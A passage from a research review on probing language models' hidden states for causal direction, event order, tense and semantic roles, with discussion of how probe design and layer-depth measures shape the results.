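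Reversal doesn't help if the task is to separate correct causal statements from incorrect ones. The reversed sentence about the vase is the implausible one, so a probe that detects only plausibility would classify both sentences correctly. The label has to record which event the text presents as the cause, even if that causal relation is unlikely.

### When the text contradicts common sense

The closest existing study of causal direction, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), used yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds in which the text conflicts with what is plausible, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained a logistic regression on the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict the answer that the text supports. They tested instruction-tuned open-weight decoders with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

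On 80 questions where the text contradicts common sense, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The probe's accuracy still exceeded 91.9% at layers 8 and 16, so its success didn't depend on choosing the best layer for each model. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than the one trained on the correct labels.

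Ding and Zhang report fitting the probe only on questions where the text agrees with common sense. A probe that had learned to detect plausibility from those questions would get most of those where the text contradicts common sense wrong, so plausibility is a poor explanation for the result.

It is less clear that the probe detects causal direction. Its labels are "yes" and "no", so it might instead detect whether the text supports a statement of any kind, much like the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found. Also, only some of the paired questions swap cause and effect, asking whether A causes B and then whether B causes A. Others replace "cause" with "prevent", which changes the effect but leaves A as the event that produces it. Ding and Zhang say that visible causal words can influence the result but don't account for it. Separate scores for the pairs that swap cause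 and effect, and a test on questions unrelated to cause, would help show what the probe detects.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A direct test would ask whether a given event is the cause, and would balance order of mention against the connective:

| Sentence | First event | Connective | Is the burst the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe burst, so the road sank. | burst | so | yes |
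| The road sank because the pipe burst. | sinking | because | yes |
| The pipe burst because the road sank. | burst | because | no |
| The road sank, so the pipe burst. | sinking | so | no |

Either event could cause the other, so plausibility gives little help. As with position and voice, a linear probe given only the order of mention and the connective can't exceed 75% accuracy. If all the sentences used "because", order of mention would be enough for a perfect score.

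The clause right after "because" is always the cause, so a probe could still rely on this local cue. Researchers could address this by testing on expressions absent from the training data, such as "as a result" or "led to". The test should also use new pairs of events, so that the probe can't succeed by learning that pipes bursting is usually a cause.

Testing for causal relations that no connective marks requires a different design. "The pipe burst. The road sank." has no connective, so readers infer the cause from plausibility and order in time. Removing both cues would also remove the relation, but an earlier sentence could supply it, as in Ding and Zhang's fictional worlds. "In this town, ringing brings rain" and "In this town, rain brings ringing" use the same words, and either could precede "On Sunday it rained and the bells rang." A probe at the final full stop would have to identify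 Sunday's cause from the rule, and the rule would need several wordings so that its word order didn't reveal the answer.

Nobody seems to have run either version in full. Ding and Zhang reversed cause and effect in some of their questions, and Bhattacharyya and Wein varied what each connective implied, but neither team trained a probe to identify which of two events was the cause.

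## Is the order of events decodable, or only tense and order of mention?

Probes have read several kinds of information about time from hidden states, but most of it does not concern which of two events in a text came first. Studies of "time" in language models have looked for at least four different things:

| Target | Example | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | "rang" is past | the form of one verb |
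| Time expression | "yesterday", "in March" | one phrase and the calendar |
| Date of a known person or event | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | facts learned in training |
| Temporal relation | The guard left before the alarm rang. | two events and how the text links them |

Only the temporal relation describes how two events relate to each other. In the last example, both verbs are in the past tense, there is no time expression, and neither event has a known date, so even decoding the first three targets perfectly would not show which event came first.

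### Tense

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) probed for tense in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used 10,000 English sentences, about a third each in the past, present and future. They first asked each model for the tense of each sentence. Then they gave it the sentence without the question and trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token to predict the model's own answer.

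At layer 16 of Llama (50% depth), the probe reached an F1 of 0.95 against the model's answers and 0.89 against the correct labels. A probe trained on shuffled hidden states reached 0.36 and 0.28. In both models, F1 was already high in the early layers.

This is expected, because a word or ending such as "will" or "-ed" often marks the tense, and attention only has to carry that information to the last token. Valer and colleagues didn't test a probe on the input embeddings, so it is unclear how much the layers add to the information already there.

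A difference in tense between two verbs can help order the events. "The alarm rang. The guard had left." puts the leaving first, whereas "The alarm rang. The guard left." normally puts it second. But the labels past, present and future don't distinguish "left" from "had left", and ordering the events requires comparing both verbs.

Systems built to extract event order seem to rely on cues such as tense and time words. *WISTERIA* (2026) describes one for TimeBank-Dense and MATRES, two collections of texts in which annotators marked how events relate in time. About a fifth of the tokens that received the most attention were in the past tense or the perfect. When the system compared two events, its attention shifted towards verbs and words such as "before" and "during". These findings come from the attention weights of a system trained for the task, so they don't show what an ordinary language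 model represents at each layer.

### Months and dates

Some time expressions do relate to each other. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts about a conference scheduled between two dates, such as 13 January and 13 March. The models had to supply the date that completes "the same time as between May 13 and". To answer "July", a model has to infer the unstated two-month interval.

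They varied the three months independently and split the last token's hidden state into a part for each month alone and a part for each combination of months. The part for the combination of the first two months is what remains after subtracting their separate effects, like the product of position and voice in the example of the doctor and the lawyer. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this part depended mainly on the interval between those two months. Removing it reduced accuracy most about halfway through the model.

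However, the calendar fixes the interval between January and March, so the model doesn't have to work out from the text which comes first. The hidden states also encoded the intervals between the other pairs of months. The task doesn't require these intervals, and removing them had little effect.

The best-known probes for time predict dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when news headlines appeared. They used the hidden state at the last token of the name or headline. The predictions improved over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They also found neurons that tracked dates, whereas Griffiths and Musolesi's time neurons were tied to phrases such as "yesterday".

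Later studies have examined how models use dates. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) found that when a prompt asks about a fact that held in a particular year, such as which team a player belonged to, the model mainly merges the year into its representation of the subject. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 20 models in five languages. In languages with plenty of training text, the best predictor of performance on tasks such as date arithmetic was how linearly the model represented time. It mattered more in languages with little training text whether the tokenizer broke dates into awkward pieces.

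In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were right only about half the time when asked whether one major historical event happened before another, which is no better than guessing. Models in the study were generally much better at naming the year of an event. But Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, found that GPT-5, a newer model, put lists of known events in order without error when it had enough room to reason.

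A linear probe can compare dates by itself. Suppose a hidden state encodes the years d₁ and d₂ of two events along separate directions. The difference d₂ − d₁ is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute it, and it is positive whenever the first event is earlier. The probe could therefore order the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall correctly even if the model had never compared them. A test of whether the model works out event order from the text needs events without known dates.

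### "Before", "after" and the order of mention

With undated events, a probe may still rely on which event the text mentions first. These four sentences separate order of mention from order in time:

| Sentence | First event mentioned | Connective | Did the guard leave first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard left before the alarm rang. | leaving | before | yes |
| The alarm rang before the guard left. | ringing | before | no |
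| The guard left after the alarm rang. | leaving | after | no |
| The alarm rang after the guard left. | ringing | after | yes |

The earlier event comes first in the text in two of the four, and each connective occurs once with "yes" and once with "no". As with position and voice, a linear probe that has only the order of mention and the connective can't exceed 75% accuracy. In a decoder, the probe also has to use a token after the second event, such as the full stop.

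The sentences need to vary which event is in the main clause, as well as the order of mention. Moving the connective to the front, as in "Before the alarm rang, the guard left," changes only the order of mention. If the guard's leaving is always in the main clause, "before" always means that the guard left first and "after" always means that the alarm rang first, so the connective alone would give a perfect score. A full set has eight sentences, which combine the two choices of main-clause event, the two connectives and the two positions of the connective. The answer then depends on order of mention, connective and position of the connective together, and a linear probe given these cues separately can still reach at most 75%, as with the "so" and "yet" sentences.

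As with "because", a probe could rely on the connective next to an event, so the test should include connectives that were not in the probe's training data. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a set of questions for testing models' answers, has suitable sentences with 24 temporal connectives and invented events, such as "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened." Because the events are invented, nobody can guess their order from dates or from what usually happens.

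*On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of a balanced design. Its recordings come in pairs that contain the same two sounds in opposite orders. The model gets the same question about both recordings, so neither the identity of the sounds nor the wording of the question reveals the answer.

A probe trained on unbalanced data could succeed by using order of mention instead of order of events, because models encode order of mention linearly too. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports directions in the attention heads of Llama 3.1 that sort passages by their position in a text. The signal was strongest at layers 2 and 8 in the 8-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 in the 70-billion-parameter one, all in the first quarter of the network. The order in which a model learned facts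 can also be decodable, though it too differs from the order of events in a story. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), linear probes distinguished with over 90% accuracy between things a model had learned about in the first and the last of six rounds of fine-tuning.

### How much ordinary text gives away

How well order of mention predicts the order of events varies much between collections. In the news articles examined in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023), events were mentioned in chronological order in 56% of pairs. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 narratives, mostly in the style of personal stories, where the figure was 76% of the pairs with a clear before or after. A probe with 75% accuracy would therefore do much better than guessing from order of mention on the news articles, but slightly worse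 on the narratives.

The verbs can also indicate the order of events. According to *Improving Temporal Relation Extraction with a Globally Acquired Statistical Resource* (2018), chopping almost always happens before tasting, whichever the text mentions first. When "achieve" came before "desire" in the text, achieving was the later event in 104 of 111 cases. BERT has learned some of these regularities. In *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models* (2022), it scored about 64% at ordering the steps of familiar activities without fine-tuning.

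A probe on ordinary text therefore needs at least two baselines, one that uses only the order of mention and one that uses only the two event words.

### Event order in five collections

Layer-by-layer probes of event order seem to be rare. In the fullest one, *How About Time?*, Caselli, Dini and Dell’Orletta (2022) studied the base version of XLM-R, a 12-layer multilingual encoder. They used five collections in English, Italian, French and Spanish, annotated with temporal relations between events. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the relation from the hidden states of the two event words. Adding the average hidden state of each event's sentence usually lowered the scores.

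The table shows results for the event words alone. "Most common label" means always answering with the most common label. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The scores are equivalent to accuracy. The last column, calculated from the label counts, shows how many test pairs were labeled "before" or "after".

| Collection | Most common label | Word2vec | XLM-R, layer 1 | XLM-R, best layer | "Before" or "after" |
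|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English TimeBank | 32.1% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 40.4% (layer 11) | 62% |
| TimeBank-Dense (English) | 44.7% | 47.0% | 36.2% | 50.0% (layer 11) | 46% |
| Spanish TimeBank | 58.9% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 68.9% (layer 8) | 21% |
| Italian TimeBank | 25.3% | 44.4% | 49.0% | 62.1% (layers 6 and 7) | 27% |
| French TimeBank | 21.6% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 52.5% (layer 8) | 30% |

XLM-R's best layer beats both baselines everywhere, so context helps. But the gains are largest in Italian and French, where most labels do not concern which event came first. About a quarter of the Italian test pairs and 30% of the French ones are labeled "identity", meaning both words refer to the same event. Attention can match a repeated word with its earlier mention, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with time.

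The gain is small on English TimeBank, which has the highest share of before and after pairs. Always answering "after" gets 90 of the 280 test pairs right, and the best of the twelve layers gets about 113. Caselli and colleagues conclude that XLM-R does not encode enough information for the task. Versions of the model that others had fine-tuned for temporal reasoning generally did no better.

A good score also wouldn't prove that the model encodes the order of events. The linear classifier can't relate the two event words by itself, but it can learn that some words tend to describe early events and others late ones. In the three collections that Caselli and colleagues checked, between 29% and 58% of events appeared in both the training and test data. Word2vec gives some idea of the score possible from the words alone, but the study doesn't report balancing order of mention or include a baseline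 for it.

The best layers were at 50% to 67% depth in Spanish, Italian and French, and at 92% in both English collections. These figures can't show where event order becomes decodable, because so few pairs were about order and there was no control for order of mention. No balanced layer-by-layer probe is known for either annotated collections or synthetic stories, so we can't reliably assign event order a depth.

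### Flashbacks

Prompting experiments show that order of mention still affects recent models. Sakhawat and colleagues gave five models a narrative and a list of its events, and asked for the temporal relation between every pair. The order of the list was a second cue, because it could match or reverse the narrative's order for a given pair.

Formatting errors made many answers unusable. Among the usable ones, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on 91% to 92% of before and after pairs when the narrative, the list, or both put the earlier event first. Its accuracy fell to 74% when both put the later event first. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern and fell to 71%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite seemed to rely mainly on the list, since its accuracy was below 40% whenever the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the narrative.

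The two stronger models must therefore use more than either order alone, though many patterns in their hidden states would be consistent with this. A probe that had learned only order of mention would be right on three quarters of the pairs in these narratives, despite getting every flashback wrong.

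## Do these components appear in a fixed order across the layers?

The depth at which roles are easiest to read varies between models, and nobody has established a depth for event order. The sequence could still be the same in every model, with roles, for instance, always becoming readable before causal relations. The best-known evidence for a fixed sequence is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which found that grammar comes first in BERT, followed by roles. However, it had no separate tasks for polarity or event order, and its method of measurement may have produced part of the sequence.

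### Grammar first, then roles

Language software used to work as a pipeline, a sequence of programs that each handled one step. One program labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and the next worked out the grammatical structure. Later programs used that structure to label roles and to resolve coreference, which means deciding which expressions refer to the same person or thing. BERT's designers didn't build in a pipeline, but Tenney and colleagues asked whether its layers had learned to follow the same steps.

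They probed BERT on eight tasks: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, names, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles, and relations between two nouns. The classifier was a small neural network that received only the hidden states of the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. For a semantic role, those words were the verb and one participant, and the classifier chose a label such as ARG0.

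On average, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links, roles and coreference. Cause was measured only as one of several relations between nouns and had no score of its own.

The order did not hold for every sentence. In one about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, meaning the team, only after identifying it as the one being "smoked". Here the role helped to determine the type of name, whereas a traditional pipeline usually identifies names before roles.

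### Centre of gravity and expected layer

To put the tasks in order, Tenney and colleagues reduced each one to a single number, in two different ways. For the centre of gravity, the classifier receives a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers and learns the weights during training. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ, and the weights are positive and add up to 1, then

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 0, 1, …, L

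Layer 0 is the input embedding and L is the last layer. A classifier that relied entirely on layer 9 would have a centre of gravity of 9. Conia and Navigli used the same kind of weights to compare verb senses with sets of roles.

The expected layer uses scores instead of weights. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of classifiers, the first on layer 0 alone, the next on layers 0 and 1, and so on. If S(ℓ) is the score with layers 0 to ℓ, the gain from layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1), and

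expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

This is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer adds. Here is an invented example with four layers above the embedding:

| Layer | Score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.26 | 0.43 |

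The expected layer is 0.43 / 0.26 ≈ 1.65, but the best layer, where the score first reaches its maximum, is layer 3. Both numbers describe the same profile correctly. A study that reported the best layer would place the property almost twice as deep as one that reported the expected layer.

### Where the two measures disagree

The two measures put the tasks in a similar order but at very different depths. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7 (4% to 29% depth), while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20 (38% to 83%). Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a classifier can guess from superficial cues, while difficult examples need later layers. So the results don't identify a single depth at which BERT encodes roles, even for one model and one dataset.

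Proto-roles and relations between nouns have no clear place in the sequence. Their weights were spread over almost the whole network, and the classifiers kept improving up to the highest layers. The centre of gravity is misleading in such cases because 25 equal weights give a value of 12, the same as a classifier that uses only layer 12. Proietti and colleagues also found no significant differences in depth when they probed proto-roles in the 24-layer BERT. Of the tasks closest to the four components, only role labels have a reasonably clear place in the sequence.

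The expected layer shows where information becomes available, but not whether later layers keep it. Each classifier in the series can still use all the earlier layers, so its score should not fall when information fades higher up.

### How the measure and the data can produce an order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not firmly support separate stages. They designed a probe, GridLoc, that accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. A random seed sets the arbitrary starting point of a probe's training, so results that change with the seed are partly due to chance. With GridLoc, they found stronger regularities than those across layers, and they suggest that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

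The formula for the expected layer shows why random seeds matter. Suppose the scores in the example come from a 24-layer network and stay at 0.86 from layer 3 onwards. The expected layer is still 1.65. Now suppose the score slips by 0.01 at layer 24, as it might with a different seed. The expected layer becomes

(0.43 − 24 × 0.01) / (0.26 − 0.01) = 0.19 / 0.25 = 0.76

A one-point drop has more than halved the result, because the formula multiplies each gain or loss by the layer number. A one-point rise would have increased it to about 2.5. Differences of a layer or two between tasks therefore mean little unless they persist when training is repeated.

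The order can also change with the mix of sentences, even in the same network. In a hypothetical network, the agent becomes readable at layer 2 in active sentences and at layer 8 in passive ones, with the same gain per sentence. The expected layer for roles is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 if 90% of the sentences are active, and 5 if half are. A grammatical task with an expected layer of 4 would come after roles in the first collection and before them in the second.

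Tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A part of speech concerns one word, a role usually links words in the same clause, and coreference can link words in different sentences. If a network needs more layers to connect distant words, the tasks could appear in roughly the pipeline's order for that reason alone.

Distance may explain much of the depth profile in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026). McGovern and colleagues probed Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for rhetorical parallelism, the repetition of a pattern such as "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened". Given one phrase from a Latin sermon, the probe ranked other phrases from the same sermon by how closely they paralleled it. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every true parallel comes before every other phrase.

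The score rose from about 0.74 in the first three layers to 0.93 or 0.94 around layers 8 and 9. This rise may show only that information about position becomes easier to read, rather than a stage at which the model recognises rhetorical patterns. Parallel phrases tend to be close together, so in the 1-billion-parameter model, a ranking based only on the distance between the phrases scored 0.98, more than any probe on the hidden states alone.

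McGovern and colleagues also trained probes to match stories that illustrate the same proverb. The scores were low, between 0.33 and 0.35 at every layer. But when the probe could learn a weight for each layer, the weights increased gradually towards the later layers. A centre of gravity calculated from these weights would lie in the upper half of the network, even though no layer there was noticeably better than the rest.

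### Other languages and newer models

An order found in one English model might be specific to that model. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested a Dutch BERT and the multilingual BERT on four tasks. Both roughly followed the pipeline order, but the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model.

The same study also looked more closely at parts of speech, the first step of the pipeline, and found that this information was spread over several parts of the network. Averaging over all parts of speech had made it look more localized than it was. Averaging over role labels could have the same effect, since "who" and "where" may depend on different cues.

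Michael Li and Nishant Subramani extended the comparison to newer decoders in *Echoes of BERT* (2025), a version of the study cited earlier in this report as *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They used linear and nonlinear classifiers to probe 25 models, from the basic BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks that included semantic roles, proto-roles and relations. The broad order was again syntax in the early layers, meaning in the middle and discourse in the later ones.

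This makes it unlikely that the order is specific to BERT, but the doubts about the tasks remain. If coreference comes late in BERT because the words it links are far apart, it should come late in Qwen2.5 for the same reason. The abstract of the 2026 version also leaves out the eight-task comparison and focuses on two simpler properties, lexical identity (which dictionary word a token belongs to) and inflection (such as singular or plural).

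A linear probe could read inflection throughout the network, while lexical identity was prominent early and grew weaker with depth. A property that first appears in early layers is therefore not necessarily confined to them. It may remain readable to the end or gradually fade, and the expected layer can be the same in both cases.

### Tense, language, subjectivity and truth

Valer and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of different properties in recent decoders. They probed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B for a text's tense, its language, whether it was subjective, and whether it was true, using the same method for all four. Surface features became readable in the early layers, while more abstract properties were most readable in the middle layers.

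This fits a weak form of the pipeline claim, but, as with tense, the probes learned to predict the probability that the model gave to each possible answer, rather than the correct answer. Valer and colleagues measured the mismatch between the probes' probabilities and the model's by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. For tense at the last layer, it was about 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma.

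The difference matters most for subjectivity. Llama often failed to recognise subjective statements, but a linear probe on its middle layers could roughly predict its wrong answers. We can use that depth to locate where Llama's judgement becomes readable, but not where Llama distinguishes opinions from facts. A model that always gave the same answer would be even easier to predict, so Valer and colleagues also calculated a score to detect such cases.

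The four properties tested do not include roles, cause or event order. They do include truth, but truth is not the same as polarity. The results therefore support a general progression from surface to abstract properties, but they do not show where roles, polarity, cause and time fall within it.

### Which depths can be compared?

The table gives the main depths found for each component. Rows with the same letter come from the same study and use the same kind of probe and target, so their depths can be compared. A dash means the row should not be compared with any other.

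| Component | What the probe reads | Model | Depth | Study | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Subject or object, for nouns in unexpected roles | BERT base | High only after the middle layers | Papadimitriou and colleagues | – |
| Roles | Answer to a question about a verb | GPT-2 Small | Best at 92% | Griffiths and Musolesi | A |
| Roles | Answer to a question about a verb | Pythia-410M | Best at 42% | Griffiths and Musolesi | A |
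| Roles | Whether two sentences have the same giver | GPT-2 Small | Best at 42% | Denning and colleagues | – |
| Roles | A verb's set of roles | BERT base | Largest weights at 50% to 83% | Conia and Navigli | – |
| Polarity | "Not" or "indeed" | Llama-3.1-8B | By 13% | Zhou and colleagues | – |
| Polarity | Truth of affirmative statements | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | From 13% | Poulis and colleagues | B |
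| Polarity | Truth of affirmative and negated statements | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Only after 31% | Poulis and colleagues | B |
| Cause | Whether a verb is causative | BERT base, fine-tuned | Best in the upper layers | Seyffarth and colleagues | – |
| Cause | Discourse tasks, averaged | BERT base | Best at 58% to 83% | Koto and colleagues | – |
| Cause | "Able" or "unable" after "so" or "yet" | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Near perfect at 41% to 44% | Bhattacharyya and Wein | – |
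| Time | Tense | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | High from the early layers | Valer and colleagues | – |
| Time | Relation between events, Spanish, Italian and French | XLM-R base | Best at 50% to 67% | Caselli and colleagues | C |
| Time | Relation between events, English | XLM-R base | Best at 92% | Caselli and colleagues | C |

None of the three groups includes more than one component. Sorting the rows by depth does not show that models process negation first, then cause, then the order of events. The role results alone range from 42% to 92%, so the choice of model and task can matter more than the component. The column also mixes best layers, learned weights and the first layers with high scores, which can differ greatly even for a single profile.

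In groups A and C, the best depth varies with the model and the collection of texts, though the collections also differ in their mix of labels. Only group B shows an order within one model. The probes could separate true from false affirmative statements several layers before they could take "not" into account.

There is good reason to expect that order, because a network needs both the bare claim and the "not" before it can combine them, just as it needs position and voice before it can identify the agent. But these inputs may not be readable first at the probed token, because the network may combine them at another token and copy only the result to the probed one.

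No similar argument puts one of the four components before another. A model can register that "The guard did not leave" is negative without identifying why the guard stayed, and can work out that the alarm rang first without identifying who set it off. Cause and time are a partial exception. If a text says that the sinking road burst the pipe, the sinking cannot have begun after the burst, so anything that identifies the cause also gives their order. But the order doesn't identify the cause, since an alarm can ring before a guard leaves without making the guard leave.

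To test for a common order, researchers would need to probe all four components in the same models, at the same token and with the same measure. A single sentence can carry all four labels: "Because the alarm had rung, the guard called the doctor but not the lawyer." The test set would also need sentences in which one event precedes another without causing it. Otherwise, the probes for cause and time could have matching depth profiles only because they detect the same information.

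## How much of a depth profile comes from the design of the probe?

The depths researchers find for the four components would depend on their choice of token and measure even if they used the same ones for all four. The design of a probe can move the best layer, flatten a profile or give it a peak. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared ten models in *Where meaning lives* and found that changing how they extracted hidden states affected the results about as much as changing the model.

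### Before and after the decisive word

As in the example of the doctor and the lawyer, a probe on a decoder can't recover the tiger's role in "The tiger was punched" from the activations at "tiger", because those activations don't depend on later words. It may be able to recover the role at the full stop.

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues measured this difference in Modern Greek. Greek marks subjects and objects with case endings, so a verb can come before or after its subject without changing who does what. Their sentences resembled "The teacher that the student likes is leaving", where the words after "that" were either in the usual order, "the student likes", or had the verb first, "likes the student". They ran 128 sentences through a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell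 the two orders apart.

When the probe used only the tokens up to and including "that", it was at chance at every layer, because the two versions are identical up to that point. With the tokens after "that", the probe beat chance from the early layers, did best in the middle layers and fell back towards chance at the end. The shape of the depth profile therefore depended on which tokens the probe used, even though the sentences and the model were the same.

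For each sentence and layer, the probe received only four summary statistics of the hidden states: the mean, the variance and two measures of the shape of the distribution. These ignore token order, so they would be the same for both versions at the input embeddings, and any difference must come from the layers. But the student does the liking in both versions, so the profile shows where word order is readable and does not show where the model computes the roles.

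### A late-layer probe on early layers

Training a separate probe at each layer can't show whether two layers encode the information in the same way. To find out, Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to each earlier layer. The probe should have beaten chance if the late layers had encoded word order in the same way as the early ones, only more weakly, and should have been at chance if the two encodings had been unrelated.

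The probe scored below chance on several consecutive early layers, so it tended to rank the two orders the wrong way round. The weights of the layer-by-layer probes also changed sign around layer 22, about 70% depth. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode the unusual order in the direction of the usual one, though they say establishing this would require an intervention.

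On those early layers, the late probe classified 99.3% of the sentences with the unusual order as having the usual one. This is their most striking figure, but it is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the probe also classified 98.0% of the other sentences that way. It gave almost every sentence the same label and was right 49.3% of the time. A general shift in the four statistics between early and late layers could produce this without any reversal. The below-chance ranking is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the probe's cutoff between the two labels.

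A reversal would also distort the centre of gravity, because its layer weights are all positive. If a property points one way in the middle layers and the opposite way in the late ones, the signals cancel in the average. The classifier would perform best with its weight on one group of layers, so the other group would look uninformative.

### One word, one question or fifty sentences

Tikhomirova and Wulff trained linear probes on five encoders and five decoders, with up to 32 billion parameters, to predict 58 properties of single words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant they are. They obtained each word's hidden state in three ways: by giving the model the word alone, by putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and by averaging its hidden states over 50 sentences from the web.

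Context improved the predictions for all 58 properties and raised the median R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, by 0.106. The probes did best in later layers when given isolated words, and their scores varied more with depth than they did with context, where they stayed at 80% to 90% of their peak through much of the network. A researcher who used only isolated words would therefore have placed these properties deeper and in a narrower range of layers.

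Some findings held when the method changed. The last layer was never the best by Tikhomirova and Wulff's main measure. With the 50-sentence averages, word frequency tended to be most readable at an earlier layer than concreteness or pleasantness, in both encoders and decoders. However, a word by itself has no role to decode, and none of these properties is a relation between participants or events.

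For relations, researchers must also decide whether to read one token or average over the whole sentence. Suppose only the full stop of a ten-token sentence carries the role of "doctor", as +1 for agent and −1 for patient along some direction. Averaging shrinks this signal to ±0.1 and adds variation from the other nine tokens. A probe with a penalty on large weights may then miss the signal. But averaging can help if the signal appears at different tokens in different constructions.

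Researchers also choose which part of each layer to probe. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) probed Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B for four relations between words: synonyms, opposites, more general terms and more specific terms. Probes usually did better on the complete hidden state than on the output of the attention or feed-forward part alone. For more specific terms, such as "beagle" for "dog", the attention output gave better results in the two small models but not in Llama.

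### The same sentences with different role labels

Linguists disagree about how many roles there are. In "Mary bought a car", Mary is ARG0 in PropBank, an agent in VerbNet and a buyer in FrameNet. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) tested whether the choice of labels affects a depth profile. The study used the 12-layer multilingual BERT and English sentences that had all three kinds of label, so only the labels differed. Its linear probe read the hidden states of the verb and one participant, and learned separate layer weights for each.

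The table gives the centres of gravity, with layers numbered from 0 to 11. Kuznetsov and Gurevych repeated the experiment on a smaller German collection.

| Labels | English, verb | English, participant | German, verb | German, participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5.47 | 6.11 | 5.18 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet | 4.28 | 6.05 | 5.24 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet | 4.36 | 6.16 | 5.13 | 5.75 |

In English, the choice of role labels shifted the depth profile by more than a layer at the verb but hardly at all at the participant. Kuznetsov and Gurevych explain that VerbNet and FrameNet define their roles for groups of verbs with related meanings. Information about which verb is present therefore helps the probe, and that information is easy to read in the early layers. PropBank's labels are closer to grammar, and the weights for them at the verb resembled those for grammatical links.

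In German, PropBank no longer stood out. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suspect this is because earlier researchers had partly converted the German labels from FrameNet's. The objects of the German verbs for "welcome", "criticise" and "regret" are all labelled ARG3, because FrameNet puts these verbs in one group, while the object of "defend" is labelled ARG1. So two datasets can both use "PropBank roles" but require the probe to learn different distinctions.

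Splitting up a label can also reveal a pattern. Tenney and colleagues found no clear place for proto-roles in BERT when one classifier predicted all the properties together. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate probe for each of eleven properties. The probes for agent-like properties worked well. For example, R² was 0.78 for awareness, compared with 0.11 for whether the participant was destroyed. At the participant token, most of the agent-like properties had layer weights similar to those for roles. Grammatical subjects also tend to have these properties, so the probes may have detected grammar again.

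### Small datasets and pairs of sentences

The German centres of gravity for verbs lie close together and not far from 5.5, the value that twelve equal layer weights would give. This may be partly because the German collection has about a fifth as many tokens as the English one. In his thesis, *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*, Kuznetsov (2021) trained the English probes on as few as 100 sentences. The layer weights became more even as he used fewer sentences, although the rough pattern was already visible with 500 to 1,000.

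Similar weights across layers therefore have two possible explanations. The model may spread the information over many layers, as Tenney and colleagues concluded for proto-roles, or the probe may have had too few examples to find the most useful layers. Changing the source of the texts affected the profiles less than reducing the amount of text. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical links gave similar profiles on four English collections from different sources.

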